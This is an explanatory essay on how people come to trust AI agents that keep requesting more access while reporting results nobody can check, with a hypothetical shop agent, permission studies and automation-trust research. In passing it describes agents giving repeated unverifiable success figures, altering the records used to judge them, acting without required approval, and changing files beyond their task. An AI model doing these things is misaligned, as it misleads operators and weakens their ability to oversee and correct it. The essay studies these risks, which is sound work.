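# Human trust in AI systems that keep asking for more access and make claims no one can check

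## The situation: more access requested, results that cannot be confirmed

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as files, accounts, payments or commands, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a cycle in which it plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and decides what it may do.

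AI agents often reach the limit of their permissions partway through a task and ask for more. An agent may justify the request by citing past results. If the operator cannot confirm those results, the decision depends on how much the operator trusts the agent, and that trust is partly based on the agent's own reports. Engineers and psychologists have studied trust in autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls for decades, but research on how people respond to permission requests from AI agents is only a few years old.

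### An agent in a small shop

In a hypothetical case, the owner of an online kitchenware shop has no staff and sets up an AI agent to manage prices and advertising. At first the agent can only read sales data and make suggestions, and the owner enters the new prices herself. After a month it asks for permission to change prices directly and reports that its last changes raised sales by 12%. She agrees. Some weeks later it asks to spend the advertising budget and again reports that its last changes raised sales by 12%. Then it asks to pay the suppliers and reports the same figure.

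Shops of this sort exist. Rijo reported in *Amazon's Seller Assistant gains 24/7 pricing and restocking workflows* (2026) that Amazon's agent for merchants can now watch prices and stock and prepare or make changes while the merchant is logged off, though Amazon says a person still approves the actions. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes an agent called Luna that picks the products and sets the prices for a whole boutique in San Francisco. The closest match to the kitchenware shop's staged permissions is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which an agent ran a small office shop. In the second phase, the experimenters gave the agent customer records, the purchase cost of its stock and a web browser. They withheld the payment interface so that the agent had to check with a human before buying anything.

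### Access, trust and reliance

Access means whatever the surrounding system lets the agent read, change, spend or send, and it comes in degrees. Users of Claude can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so someone might let the agent read a calendar without asking but require approval for each invitation it sends.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or a person, will help achieve someone's goals when that person faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, such as approving an action or leaving it unchecked. Trust and reliance don't always match. The shop owner may doubt the agent and still approve its request because it is eleven at night and thirty parcels are waiting. She may also trust it but keep typing in prices by hand because she has never found time to change the settings.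 For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who work with coding agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said they trusted the tool, but added, "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

Calibrated trust matches how reliable a system is at a particular task. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's reliability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. In the shop's case, even if the first 12% was real and the agent sets prices well, that has little bearing on whether it can tell a genuine supplier's invoice from a forged one, as the last request would require.

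### Four reasons why a claim cannot be checked

An unverifiable claim is one the operator cannot check with the information, skill, time or money available. The remedy depends on which of these the operator lacks.

**The action left no record.** The agent reports that it compared forty competitors' prices before it set Tuesday's. The shop's software stores the new prices and the time of the change, but not which web pages the agent opened, so the owner has no way to confirm the comparison. Such doubts are common even among technical users. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% doubted that agents were taking the actions they claimed to take, and 57.9% of those who answered the questions on permissions wanted lasting activity records or audit logs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents and found monitoring or traces clearly present in 37. The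 paper points out that even a recorded call to another program does not show who authorised it or whether anyone independently checked the result.

**The operator lacks the skill.** The agent now controls the advertising budget and reports that it has moved money to an audience that costs less per sale. The owner can see all the figures on the advertising platform, but she does not know that they depend on the attribution window, the number of days after a click during which the platform credits a sale to the advertisement. She therefore cannot tell whether the new audience is cheaper or the window is just longer. A Shopify vice president told AdExchanger (*Shopify Noses Further Into Ad Tech With Campaign Autopilot Expansion*) that businesses of one or a few people, which are among the customers for Shopify's advertising agent, will not hire professional marketers and are often entirely unfamiliar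 with advertising. Detailed logs may not help such people much. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes agents' step-by-step records as often too long and complex to inspect easily, especially for non-technical users.

**Checking takes too much work.** The agent reports that none of its 600 price changes this week took a product below cost. The owner has every invoice and knows how to read one, but at two minutes per product the check would take her twenty hours, more time than the answer is worth to her. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of programmers, 42.1% of respondents also sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Money or a well-chosen sample can help here, since all the facts are available.

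"Raised sales by 12%" compares the shop's actual sales with what it would have sold without the changes, which no one can observe. If the new prices went live in November, income may well be 12% higher than in October, but much of that could be due to Christmas. Together, the agent's three claims imply that the shop now sells about 40% more than it would have without the agent (1.12 × 1.12 × 1.12 ≈ 1.40), provided that each gain lasted. If the owner sees no such rise, the agent can still report that sales would otherwise have collapsed, and better sales records would not show whether that is true.

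Large companies face this last obstacle too. Amazon's vice president in charge of the seller agent told Modern Retail (*The Amazon Effect*, 2025) that the company looked at whether merchants returned to the tool, acted on its recommendations and called it valuable, but that it had "not specifically measured" the effect on sales. Amazon's often-repeated figure in *Seller Assistant*, that merchants accept over 90% of the recommended actions, measures reliance and would be the same if the recommendations did nothing.

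In Project Vend, the shop visibly went from losses to mostly profitable weeks, but the cause was hard to identify. Over the same period, the experimenters had introduced newer models, better tools, stricter procedures and a second AI agent as manager, and customers had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite the manager.

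### How claims turn into access

The shop's three requests form a loop, in which each grant makes the next claim harder to judge.

It begins when the agent reports 12%, nothing contradicts the report, and the owner half-consciously counts it as a success. She has little else to go on because developers publish little that would help her. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries.

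The apparent success then leads people to grant more access. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% of respondents were more likely to give permission when they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that agents doing routine, reversible, low-stakes work could hold standing permissions based partly on a reputation score above some threshold, and lose access when they no longer meet the required measures of trust. The proposal sensibly calls for verifiable attributes, since the threshold offers no protection if the score rests on the agent's own reports of success.

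With more access, the agent takes more actions, and the owner checks a smaller share of them. When she typed in the prices herself, she saw every change, perhaps 20 a week. Now the agent makes 600 a week. If she still looks at 20, she sees about 3% of the changes, even though she never decided to be less careful. Often people do become less careful as well. After several reliable runs, 31.8% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents watched an agent less closely. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent found that newcomers let every action through automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the 750th session. Lee and See write more generally that trust "supplants supervision" where direct observation is impractical.

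However, the same study found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Approving less by hand may therefore be a shift to a different, and possibly better, kind of oversight. But it depends on noticing that something is odd. A programmer with the agent's work on the screen has a fair chance of noticing, while a shopkeeper at the packing table probably has less.

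Finally, the wider access may include the records the operator uses to judge the agent's claims. In the kitchenware shop, permission to change prices also covers the product list. The agent reasonably archives some slow sellers, and the monthly comparison, which counts only active products, now shows higher sales per product. The agent can also choose the attribution window if it has access to the advertising account, and mark invoices as settled if it has access to payments. None of this requires an intention to deceive, and operators can easily grant more access than the job needs. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues opened a whole workspace to an agent so that it could change one project, and found that it had changed others too. The agent's next report of 12% then draws on records it has altered, and a new request for access follows.

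Users cannot always take back access they have granted. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that users of one, Claude Cowork, could not revoke permission to read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it.

The loop runs the same way whether the claims are true or false. If the agent is good at its work, the owner ends up giving it access that it can use well. She gives it the same access if the 12% is noise, and nothing she has seen along the way would let her distinguish the two cases.

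### Why a request is not evidence of bad intent

A request for more access is not in itself a warning sign. An agent that needs more access can stop, ask, or act without permission, and a well-behaved agent asks. Anthropic trains Claude to do this by placing it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing pausing over assuming. The company reports that Claude checks in with the user roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. It also acknowledges drawbacks either way, since an agent that stops at every question loses most of its usefulness and one that never stops will sometimes misread what the user wanted.

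An agent that acts without asking is no more reassuring than one that keeps asking. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the work. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach still respected the limits. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes went ahead without asking, even on the "needs approval" setting. When they asked why it had created an email draft this way, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

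So the shop owner learns little from her agent's request to pay the suppliers. An agent that is doing well and could take on more of the work would ask, and so would one that is mistaken about its results. The repeated 12% is more suspicious. Hand-typed price changes, automatic price changes and an advertising campaign are quite different interventions, and three honest measurements of their effects would be unlikely to agree to the percentage point. This would be a reason to doubt the figure even if the agent had asked for nothing.

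### Granting too much and refusing useful access

The owner can grant too much access, which is the error permission researchers worry about most. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists users' tendency to do this among the well-known difficulties of any permission system, along with approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up. Lee and See use the established term "misuse" for inappropriate reliance on automation, and cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

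She can also go wrong by refusing access that would have helped her. Lee and See call this "disuse" and give the example of operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. An owner who never lets the agent change prices spends her evenings typing them in, and sells at last month's prices after a supplier has raised his.

The harm an error can do depends on the access the agent has. Reading sales data exposes information but changes nothing in the shop, and 98.1% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. The owner can correct a wrong price within the hour, after a few bad sales, but may never recover money paid to a fraudster. This is why an agent should have only the access its current task needs, and why some limits should remain however well it has performed.

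Some of these errors are also easier for her to notice than others. A payment to a false supplier eventually shows up in her bank statement, but no record shows the sales she missed by refusing the advertising request, because they too are hypothetical.

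## How operators come to trust or distrust an automated system

The shop owner came to trust her agent by reading the maker's description before she installed it, watching for a month how its suggested prices sold, and getting some idea of how it chose them. Lee and See sort the information people base their trust on into similar kinds.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish performance, process and purpose. Performance is what a system does, including how reliably it has achieved the operator's goals. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator uses it for that. The owner learns about performance when she sees that frying pans sold well at the new price, about process when she finds out that the agent looks up the purchase cost before it sets a price, and about purpose when the maker states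 that it designed the agent for small retailers. These categories resemble ability, integrity and benevolence, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman named in 1995 in research on trust between people.

People also infer one kind from another. After a good month, an owner may conclude that the agent's method is sound. If she knows that its maker designed it for shops, she may expect good prices before she has seen any. If later observations contradict the inference, she trusts the agent less. Lee and See add that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. If the owner trusts the agent only because sales rose, she has no reason to go on trusting it after a bad week. If she also knows how it sets prices, she can ask whether the method failed or a competitor held a sale.

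Zuboff's 1988 study found that workers' trust in new technology began with trial and error, then grew through understanding how the technology worked, and ended in faith. A business owner who uses a language-model agent to set prices has no fixed formula to read, so she may go from trial and error to faith with little understanding in between.

According to Lee and See, trust guides how much operators rely on a system that is too complex for them to understand completely. Their confidence in their own skill also affects this reliance. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which people used automation when they trusted it more than themselves and took manual control when they trusted themselves more. The shop owner knows what a saucepan should cost but little about advertising, so she may hand over the advertising budget more readily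 than the prices, even though she is worse at judging advertising results.

Lee and See take the terms misuse and disuse from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse includes cases where people unknowingly violate an assumption on which the system depends. For example, if the agent calculates prices from the costs in the product list, and the owner stops updating the list because the agent now "does the prices", it will sell at a loss without making an error. Overtrust makes misuse more likely and distrust makes disuse more likely, but trust can also fail to match capability in subtler ways. In Lee and See's terms, trust has low functional specificity when a person trusts a whole system equally although its parts differ in quality. An owner has this problem if she grants the agent's request to pay suppliers because it has priced products well. If her trust has low temporal specificity,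 it follows only long-term changes in capability, so it would not reflect a sudden change after the maker replaced the underlying model.

People who readily trust automation may still monitor it carefully. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. The researchers had not expected this. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

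### Learning from successes and failures

A simple statistical model shows how fast trust would change if it rested on observed performance alone. Suppose the agent has some fixed probability of setting a good price, and the owner sees after each change whether the price was good. At the outset she knows nothing, so she treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians write this starting belief as Beta(1,1). After s successes and f failures it becomes Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and the reliability she should expect is the mean of that distribution:

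(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

Before the first result, this gives 1/2. After 20 successes and no failures, it gives 21/22, about 95%. One failure then lowers the estimate to 21/23, about 91%, and she would need 21 more successes in a row to bring it back to 42/44, or 21/22.

Psychologists often find that people lose trust in automation more quickly than they gain it. This can be rational, because the model's estimate also falls faster than it rises. At 21/22, one more success would raise the estimate by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas a failure would lower it by 4.2. Someone who already expects success learns little from seeing it again. To establish that people overreact, a study would have to find that their trust falls by more than the model's estimate does.

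Early experiments could not settle this. In a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, described by Yang and colleagues, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Trust rose slightly while a pump worked and fell sharply when it failed, on trials 26 and 40. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues found a similar drop after one or two failures among about 20 successes. With so few failures, the model also predicts a sharp drop of roughly this kind.

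Yang and colleagues collected data on many more failures. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, asked them which of two pictures they had seen before. Participants chose, saw an algorithm's recommendation, and chose again. The screen then showed whether their final answer was correct. Because there were only two options, this also revealed whether the algorithm had been right. Participants then rated their trust in the algorithm from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

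A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. For an algorithm that is right 80% of the time, the Beta(1,1) model gives an average gain of about 1.8 points and an average loss of about 4.6 over the same trials. By this comparison, single failures did not damage trust much more than they should have. Roughly three correct recommendations made up for a wrong one, much as in the model.

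By the end of the experiment, however, participants trusted the algorithm less than its record warranted:

| Algorithm's reliability | Model's estimate after 40 results | Mean trust in the experiment of Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69% | 57 out of 100 |
| 80% | 79% | 74 out of 100 |
| 90% | 88% | 82 out of 100 |

The scale ran from no trust to complete trust, so a rating of 57 is not strictly a probability of 57%. Individual ratings also varied widely, especially in the 70% group. Still, the ratings fell short at all three levels.

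One explanation is that people give failures more weight than successes. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built this into a version of the Beta model in which each success adds w_s to the first number of the distribution and each failure adds w_f to the second, whereas the simple model sets both weights to 1. They fitted the weights to data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones that searched for threats. For most participants, w_f was larger than w_s. The model's typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

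Unequal weights have a lasting effect. As the number of tasks grows, trust in a system with reliability r settles at

r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

If a failure counts two and a half times as much as a success, a ratio that Guo and Yang use in an illustration, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at about 78%, and more experience will not raise it to 90%. Under the model, a failure also lowers trust more early on than after a long record. An agent that misprices a saucepan in its first week may lose access that it would have kept if it had made the same error in its sixth month.

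Giving failures more weight may be reasonable. Trust, as Lee and See define it, applies to situations in which a person can be harmed, and one price below cost may lose more than several good prices earn. People may be combining the chance of an error with the harm it would do. That would be a sensible way to decide how much to rely on a system, even if it gives a poor estimate of how reliable the system is. Not everyone learns this way. Guo and Yang found that some participants' trust fluctuated widely, and four almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did.

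Other changes in trust that Yang and colleagues measured are harder to justify. Trust fell by 5.0 points when a participant followed a wrong recommendation into a wrong answer, but by only 3.7 when the participant ignored the same kind of error and answered correctly. If the shop's agent lists a casserole at a tenth of its price and nobody visits the shop that night, the owner is likely to be more forgiving than if thirty customers had bought it, though the error is equally good evidence of the agent's reliability. Participants also gained more trust from a correct recommendation when their own first choice had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2). An operator's trust may therefore grow fastest in work that she does badly herself. This was harmless in the experiment because the screen showed the right answer, but nobody shows the owner the right answer for the shop's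 advertising.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

In the Beta model, only further successes restore trust after a failure. Robots and software can also try to restore it by apologising, explaining what went wrong or promising to do better, which researchers call trust repair. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) reports that apologies, promises and additional information can all work if well timed.

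The evidence is mixed on whether a system should accept blame for a failure. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which an apology that accepted responsibility repaired trust better than a denial, and a denial was sometimes worse than no attempt at repair. Bai and Chen got a different result, reported in *When Robots Say No* (2025), with a robot that departed from a person's instructions in a navigation task. The robot either gave no explanation or attributed its failure to a lack of integrity, a lack of ability, or external factors. Blaming external factors restored trust most, and admitting a lack of integrity restored it least. This is hard to reconcile with the finding on denials, since a robot that blames external factors also avoids responsibility. Differences in the wording or the task may explain the conflict.

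Trust repair works less well when failures recur. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises with a robot that made several errors. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after three violations of trust, none of the four fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises were about equally effective by then, and denials were consistently the least effective. *When Robots Say No* objects that the errors may have followed one another too quickly for trust to recover, so an agent that errs once a month might fare better. Promises carry an additional risk, because in research that *WSM-Aware HRI* cites, trust fell more sharply when a robot broke a promise than after simpler attempts at repair.

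How well a robot repairs trust also depends on how human-like it is and when it makes the attempt. *Rethinking Trust Repair* reports that apologies, denials and promises from a human-like robot left people with a lower opinion of its integrity than the same messages from a machine-like one. In a simulated emergency described in *When Robots Say No*, fewer people followed a robot out of the building when it tried to repair trust after its error than when it tried during the error.

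All these experiments measure whether trust goes up, which is good for the operator only if the system deserves it. An apology doesn't improve the agent's next price, but an explanation can be useful if the operator can check it. Suppose the agent sells a pan below cost and explains that the supplier's new price list arrived a day late. The owner can look up the date of the email, and if the explanation is true, the error is weaker evidence about the agent's future work. If she can't check it, she should remember that an agent could blame circumstances after almost any failure, and that this kind of explanation restored the most trust in Bai and Chen's experiment.

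### Robots that people followed or let in

The learning experiments suggest that people adjust their trust fairly sensibly, though somewhat harshly. Two experiments with robots in real buildings were much less reassuring.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led each participant to a conference room, supposedly to fill in a survey and read an article. For half of them it performed poorly on the way, going into the wrong room and circling twice before it found the right one, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had used to come in. All 26 followed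 it, including those who had just seen it get lost.

According to Ubergizmo (2016), 30people took part. The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and two never left the room, which leaves 26 out of 28. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers in total and tried variations with the others. In one, an experimenter told participants that the robot had broken down, and they followed it in the emergency anyway. In another, the robot directed six people to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo Australia reports that two of them squeezed past the furniture into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

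The participants may not have trusted the robot even at the time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered: participants may have sensed that there was no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a later paper by Wagner, one of the experimenters, describes people in emergencies as tense, confused and inclined to react to a robot without considering its performance. The experiment shows that people can rely on a system minutes after watching it fail, though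 the result applies only loosely to an owner who is hurrying to pack parcels and is not in danger.

The other experiment more closely resembles a system asking for access. For *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot outside the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, where signs told residents not to let strangers in. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which asked people as they approached, "Would you let me in?" It repeated the question if they stopped and added "Please!" if they walked on. The researchers ran 72 trials with 108 people.

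Three of 16 people who came alone let the robot in (19%), compared with ten of 14 groups (71%). The researchers then put a box of cookies on the robot, labelled it as belonging to a fictional delivery company, and had it say it was making a delivery. With these changes, 16 of 21 people who came alone let it in (76%). Some people who met the robot without the box had said they couldn't tell what it was for, but nobody who met the delivery robot gave this as a reason for their decision. In Lee and See's terms, the box and the label supplied a purpose, but that purpose was false and had no bearing on whether the robot was authorised to enter. One student asked the right question, whether the robot had a card for the door. The robot only repeated its request, and the student's group let it in.

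Booth and colleagues also report that participants mentioned a possible bomb in 15 trials and helped the robot in 13 of them (87%), compared with 51% of the remaining trials. The difference is not statistically significant, and because the researchers asked about concerns in an interview afterwards, some people may have thought of a bomb only after opening the door. The figures still suggest that people who are aware of a risk will not necessarily refuse.

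Booth and colleagues count every time someone let the robot in as overtrust, but some people had other motives. One participant said she had helped only so that she could share the video. The robot was a novelty, most of the participants were students, and the study did not compare the robot with a human stranger. A human might get in at least as easily. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Trust did play some part, since people who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help (a correlation of 0.38). They also cite evidence that people don't do whatever a robot asks. In an experiment by Salem and colleagues, a robot in a home made odd requests, such as pouring orange juice into a flower pot, and participants were less willing to do things that they could not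 undo.

### How users supervise a coding agent

The picture experiment of Yang and colleagues took about half an hour, and Lee and Moray's pasteurisation experiment stretched over three days. Anthropic's February 2026 study covers people who used its coding agent, Claude Code, over months in their own work. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces its text. The rise in full automatic approval, from roughly 20% of new users' sessions to over 40% after some 750 sessions, was gradual. As users gained experience, the share of turns in which they interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to around 9%. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts until it stops or the user stops it.)

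Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent had become that much better, less supervision could reflect calibrated trust.

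The same figures are also consistent with users growing careless. Users who review each action can refuse a bad one, but once they switch approvals off, they can only interrupt. Interruptions would therefore become more common even if users paid no more attention than before, or somewhat less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which later announced a setting that lets the agent work longer without interruption, acknowledges that manual review can become habitual and suggests that many users approve requests by reflex.

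Two features of the study make either reading uncertain. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, and Anthropic points out that some of the increase may come from people who wanted automatic approval all along and only later found the setting. The group with 750 sessions also excludes anyone who lost trust after a bad experience and stopped using the product, which would make trust appear to grow with experience even if nobody's trust had grown. Deciding between the two readings would require knowing what share of the agent's errors users catch with and without approvals, which the rates of approval and interruption don't measure.

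What people use the agent for also matters. Anthropic found that software engineering made up nearly half of agents' actions on its public programming interface, and e-commerce no more than a few percent. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works. The owner of the kitchenware shop could switch off approvals just as gradually, and for the same reasons, without a comparable test of the advertising.

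### Outcomes and reports of outcomes

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer people let an AI assistant apply permissions automatically when it made mistakes. The study's 205 participants worked through scenarios in which they trained an imaginary personal assistant and decided which data it could share, in areas such as health, finance and entertainment. Many also struggled to choose suitable permissions and allowed either too much or too little. The participants had nothing at stake, and their choices concerned data rather than money or prices, but their reaction to mistakes matches what the trust experiments found.

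Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts a person's permission decisions, so that software could make them on the person's behalf. Its predictions matched participants' choices 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it was limited to high-confidence predictions. If people tend to grant too much access, software that predicts their choices perfectly will also grant too much.

In the scenarios, the researchers decided when the assistant made a mistake and told the participants. The picture experiment also showed the correct answer after every trial. Guo and Yang explicitly assume this kind of feedback. Their model requires that each task either succeeds or fails and that the result is available immediately afterwards. They give the example of a household robot that reminds an elderly person of a doctor's appointment after the doctor has moved it. The person goes to the surgery,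 discovers the error and trusts the robot less. The person needed the visit to correct their trust because the reminder would have sounded the same if it had been right.

The shop owner seldom has such a visit. She receives a message that the last changes raised sales by 12%, and if she counts it as a success, she is updating the model with a report of an outcome rather than the outcome itself. Suppose the agent has completed 22 tasks, 20 of them well and two badly. An owner who saw the results would estimate its reliability at 21/24, or 87.5%. An owner who received 22 reports of success and counted each one as a success would estimate it at 23/24, or about 96%, and every further report of success would push her estimate closer to 100%, however often the agent failed. An owner who ignored the reports would stay at her starting estimate of 50%. Her estimate should fall somewhere between 50%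 and 96%, depending on how much more likely the agent is to report a success when the task went well than when it went badly.

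## What repeated requests do to the person who answers them

The shop owner's answer to the agent's next request depends partly on how well she thinks it has done and partly on the requests she has already answered. Those earlier requests affect her through two processes that psychologists study separately. The first is habituation, in which people pay less attention to something the more often they meet it. Approval fatigue is habituation to permission requests. The second is escalating commitment, in which people who have agreed to something small become more likely to agree to something larger.

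Habituation and escalating commitment lead to different mistakes. Suppose the agent asks before every price change, and the owner approves the fortieth request without reading it, so a $40 saucepan goes on sale for $4. This is habituation, and she would have caught the error if she had looked. Now suppose she reads the agent's whole request to pay suppliers and agrees because she already lets it spend her advertising money. This is escalating commitment, and a clearer or rarer prompt would not have helped, because she gave the request her full attention. Habituation grows with the number of requests and can set in even if she refuses them all, whereas escalating commitment can follow from a single approval, even one given weeks earlier.

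An agent that asks often and usually gets its way can cause both, and a high approval rate doesn't show which is at work.

### A small yes before a larger one

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first experiments on escalating requests in 1966 and named the technique "foot-in-the-door", after the salesman who stops a door from closing. In one experiment, they telephoned housewives and asked whether several men could come into their homes and classify all their household products. About 22% of the women who heard only this request agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap a few days earlier.

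Those women might have agreed only because they felt they knew the caller. To test this, Freedman and Fraser telephoned a third group, who agreed to answer the soap questions but were never asked them, and a fourth, who only heard a description of the organization. In these groups 33% and 28% later agreed to the visit, which was not significantly more than the 22%. Familiarity therefore explained little of the effect, which depended on the women having done the small favor.

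The second experiment asked homeowners to put a large billboard about careful driving in their front yards. Fewer than 17% agreed when this was the first request. Two weeks earlier, other homeowners had been asked to display a small sign or sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Of those asked to display a small sign about safe driving, 76% later agreed to the billboard. In each of the other three groups, between 47% and 48% agreed, even when both the cause and the task had changed. A different person made the second request, so the homeowners weren't just being polite to someone they had already helped. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favor without pressure start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

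The groups in the billboard experiment had only 19 to 25 people each, and later research found a much smaller effect. A 1984 meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the correlation between receiving a small request first and agreeing to the large one at 0.17, even under the best conditions. If half of all people agreed to the large request, that would mean roughly 58% agreed after a small request and 42% without one. The strongest results of the two 1966 experiments correspond to correlations of about 0.3 and 0.6. *Influences of past moral behavior* (2024), a meta-analysis of how good and bad deeds affect later behavior, found an effect of 0.44 standard deviations in foot-in-the-door studies, or a correlation of about 0.21.

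Both meta-analyses also found the effect only for prosocial requests, which ask for help with a good cause. This is a serious obstacle to applying the effect to AI agents. An owner who lets an agent spend an advertising budget isn't helping a charity, so she has little reason to conclude that she is generous. She might conclude that she is someone who delegates, but these experiments didn't test that.

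Whether the requester is a person or software seems to matter less. For *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), researchers invited 1,008 people by email to visit the website of a humanitarian organisation. Visitors who saw a page asking them to sign a petition before the donation page complied with the donation request more often than those who saw the donation page straight away. No person made either request, though the cause was again charitable.

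Starting with a small request can also make people less likely to agree to a larger one. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, describes several processes that can operate at the same time. A wish to be consistent favors a second yes, but reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is pushing them, works against it. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied whether the larger request came immediately or two days later, and whether the same person made it. The small request increased agreement to the larger one with and without a delay, and with both the same requester and a new one, but not in every combination.

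An agent may also ask for a lot, be refused, and then ask for less. Psychologists call this "door-in-the-face". If the owner won't let the agent pay all her suppliers, a request to pay only bills under $200 may look like a fair compromise. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), a meta-analysis of 35 years of research, found a small effect on what people said they would do (a correlation of 0.126) and no significant effect on what they did (0.052). Clicking "approve" is an action as well as a statement, so the smaller figure may be more relevant.

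Another, simpler explanation for the growing access in the kitchenware shop is that before each new request, the owner hears that sales rose by 12%. If she believes that report, she has a reason to grant more, whatever she agreed to before. The homeowners in California received no good news about the small sign before they heard about the billboard. To isolate escalating commitment, an experiment would have to give two groups the same reports and let only one of them grant the earlier, smaller permission. The evidence that a first yes leads people to give AI agents more access is indirect, and the effect is probably small.

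### One dangerous prompt among many harmless ones

The evidence on habituation is more directly relevant. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, which it reported in the August 2026 article announcing automated review as the default in its coding agent. The testers worked in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's commands as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

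Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, or about 5%.

People also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation during the session would produce this decline, but it doesn't explain most of the failures, because five out of six testers approved a dangerous command even near the beginning. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their everyday work, and may also have cared little about code that wasn't theirs.

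The decline calls for some caution because each tester saw only one altered prompt, so the two percentages compare different people at different points. The article doesn't say whether the altered prompt was placed at random. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, part of the drop would be due to their clicking habits rather than the effect of answering fifty prompts.

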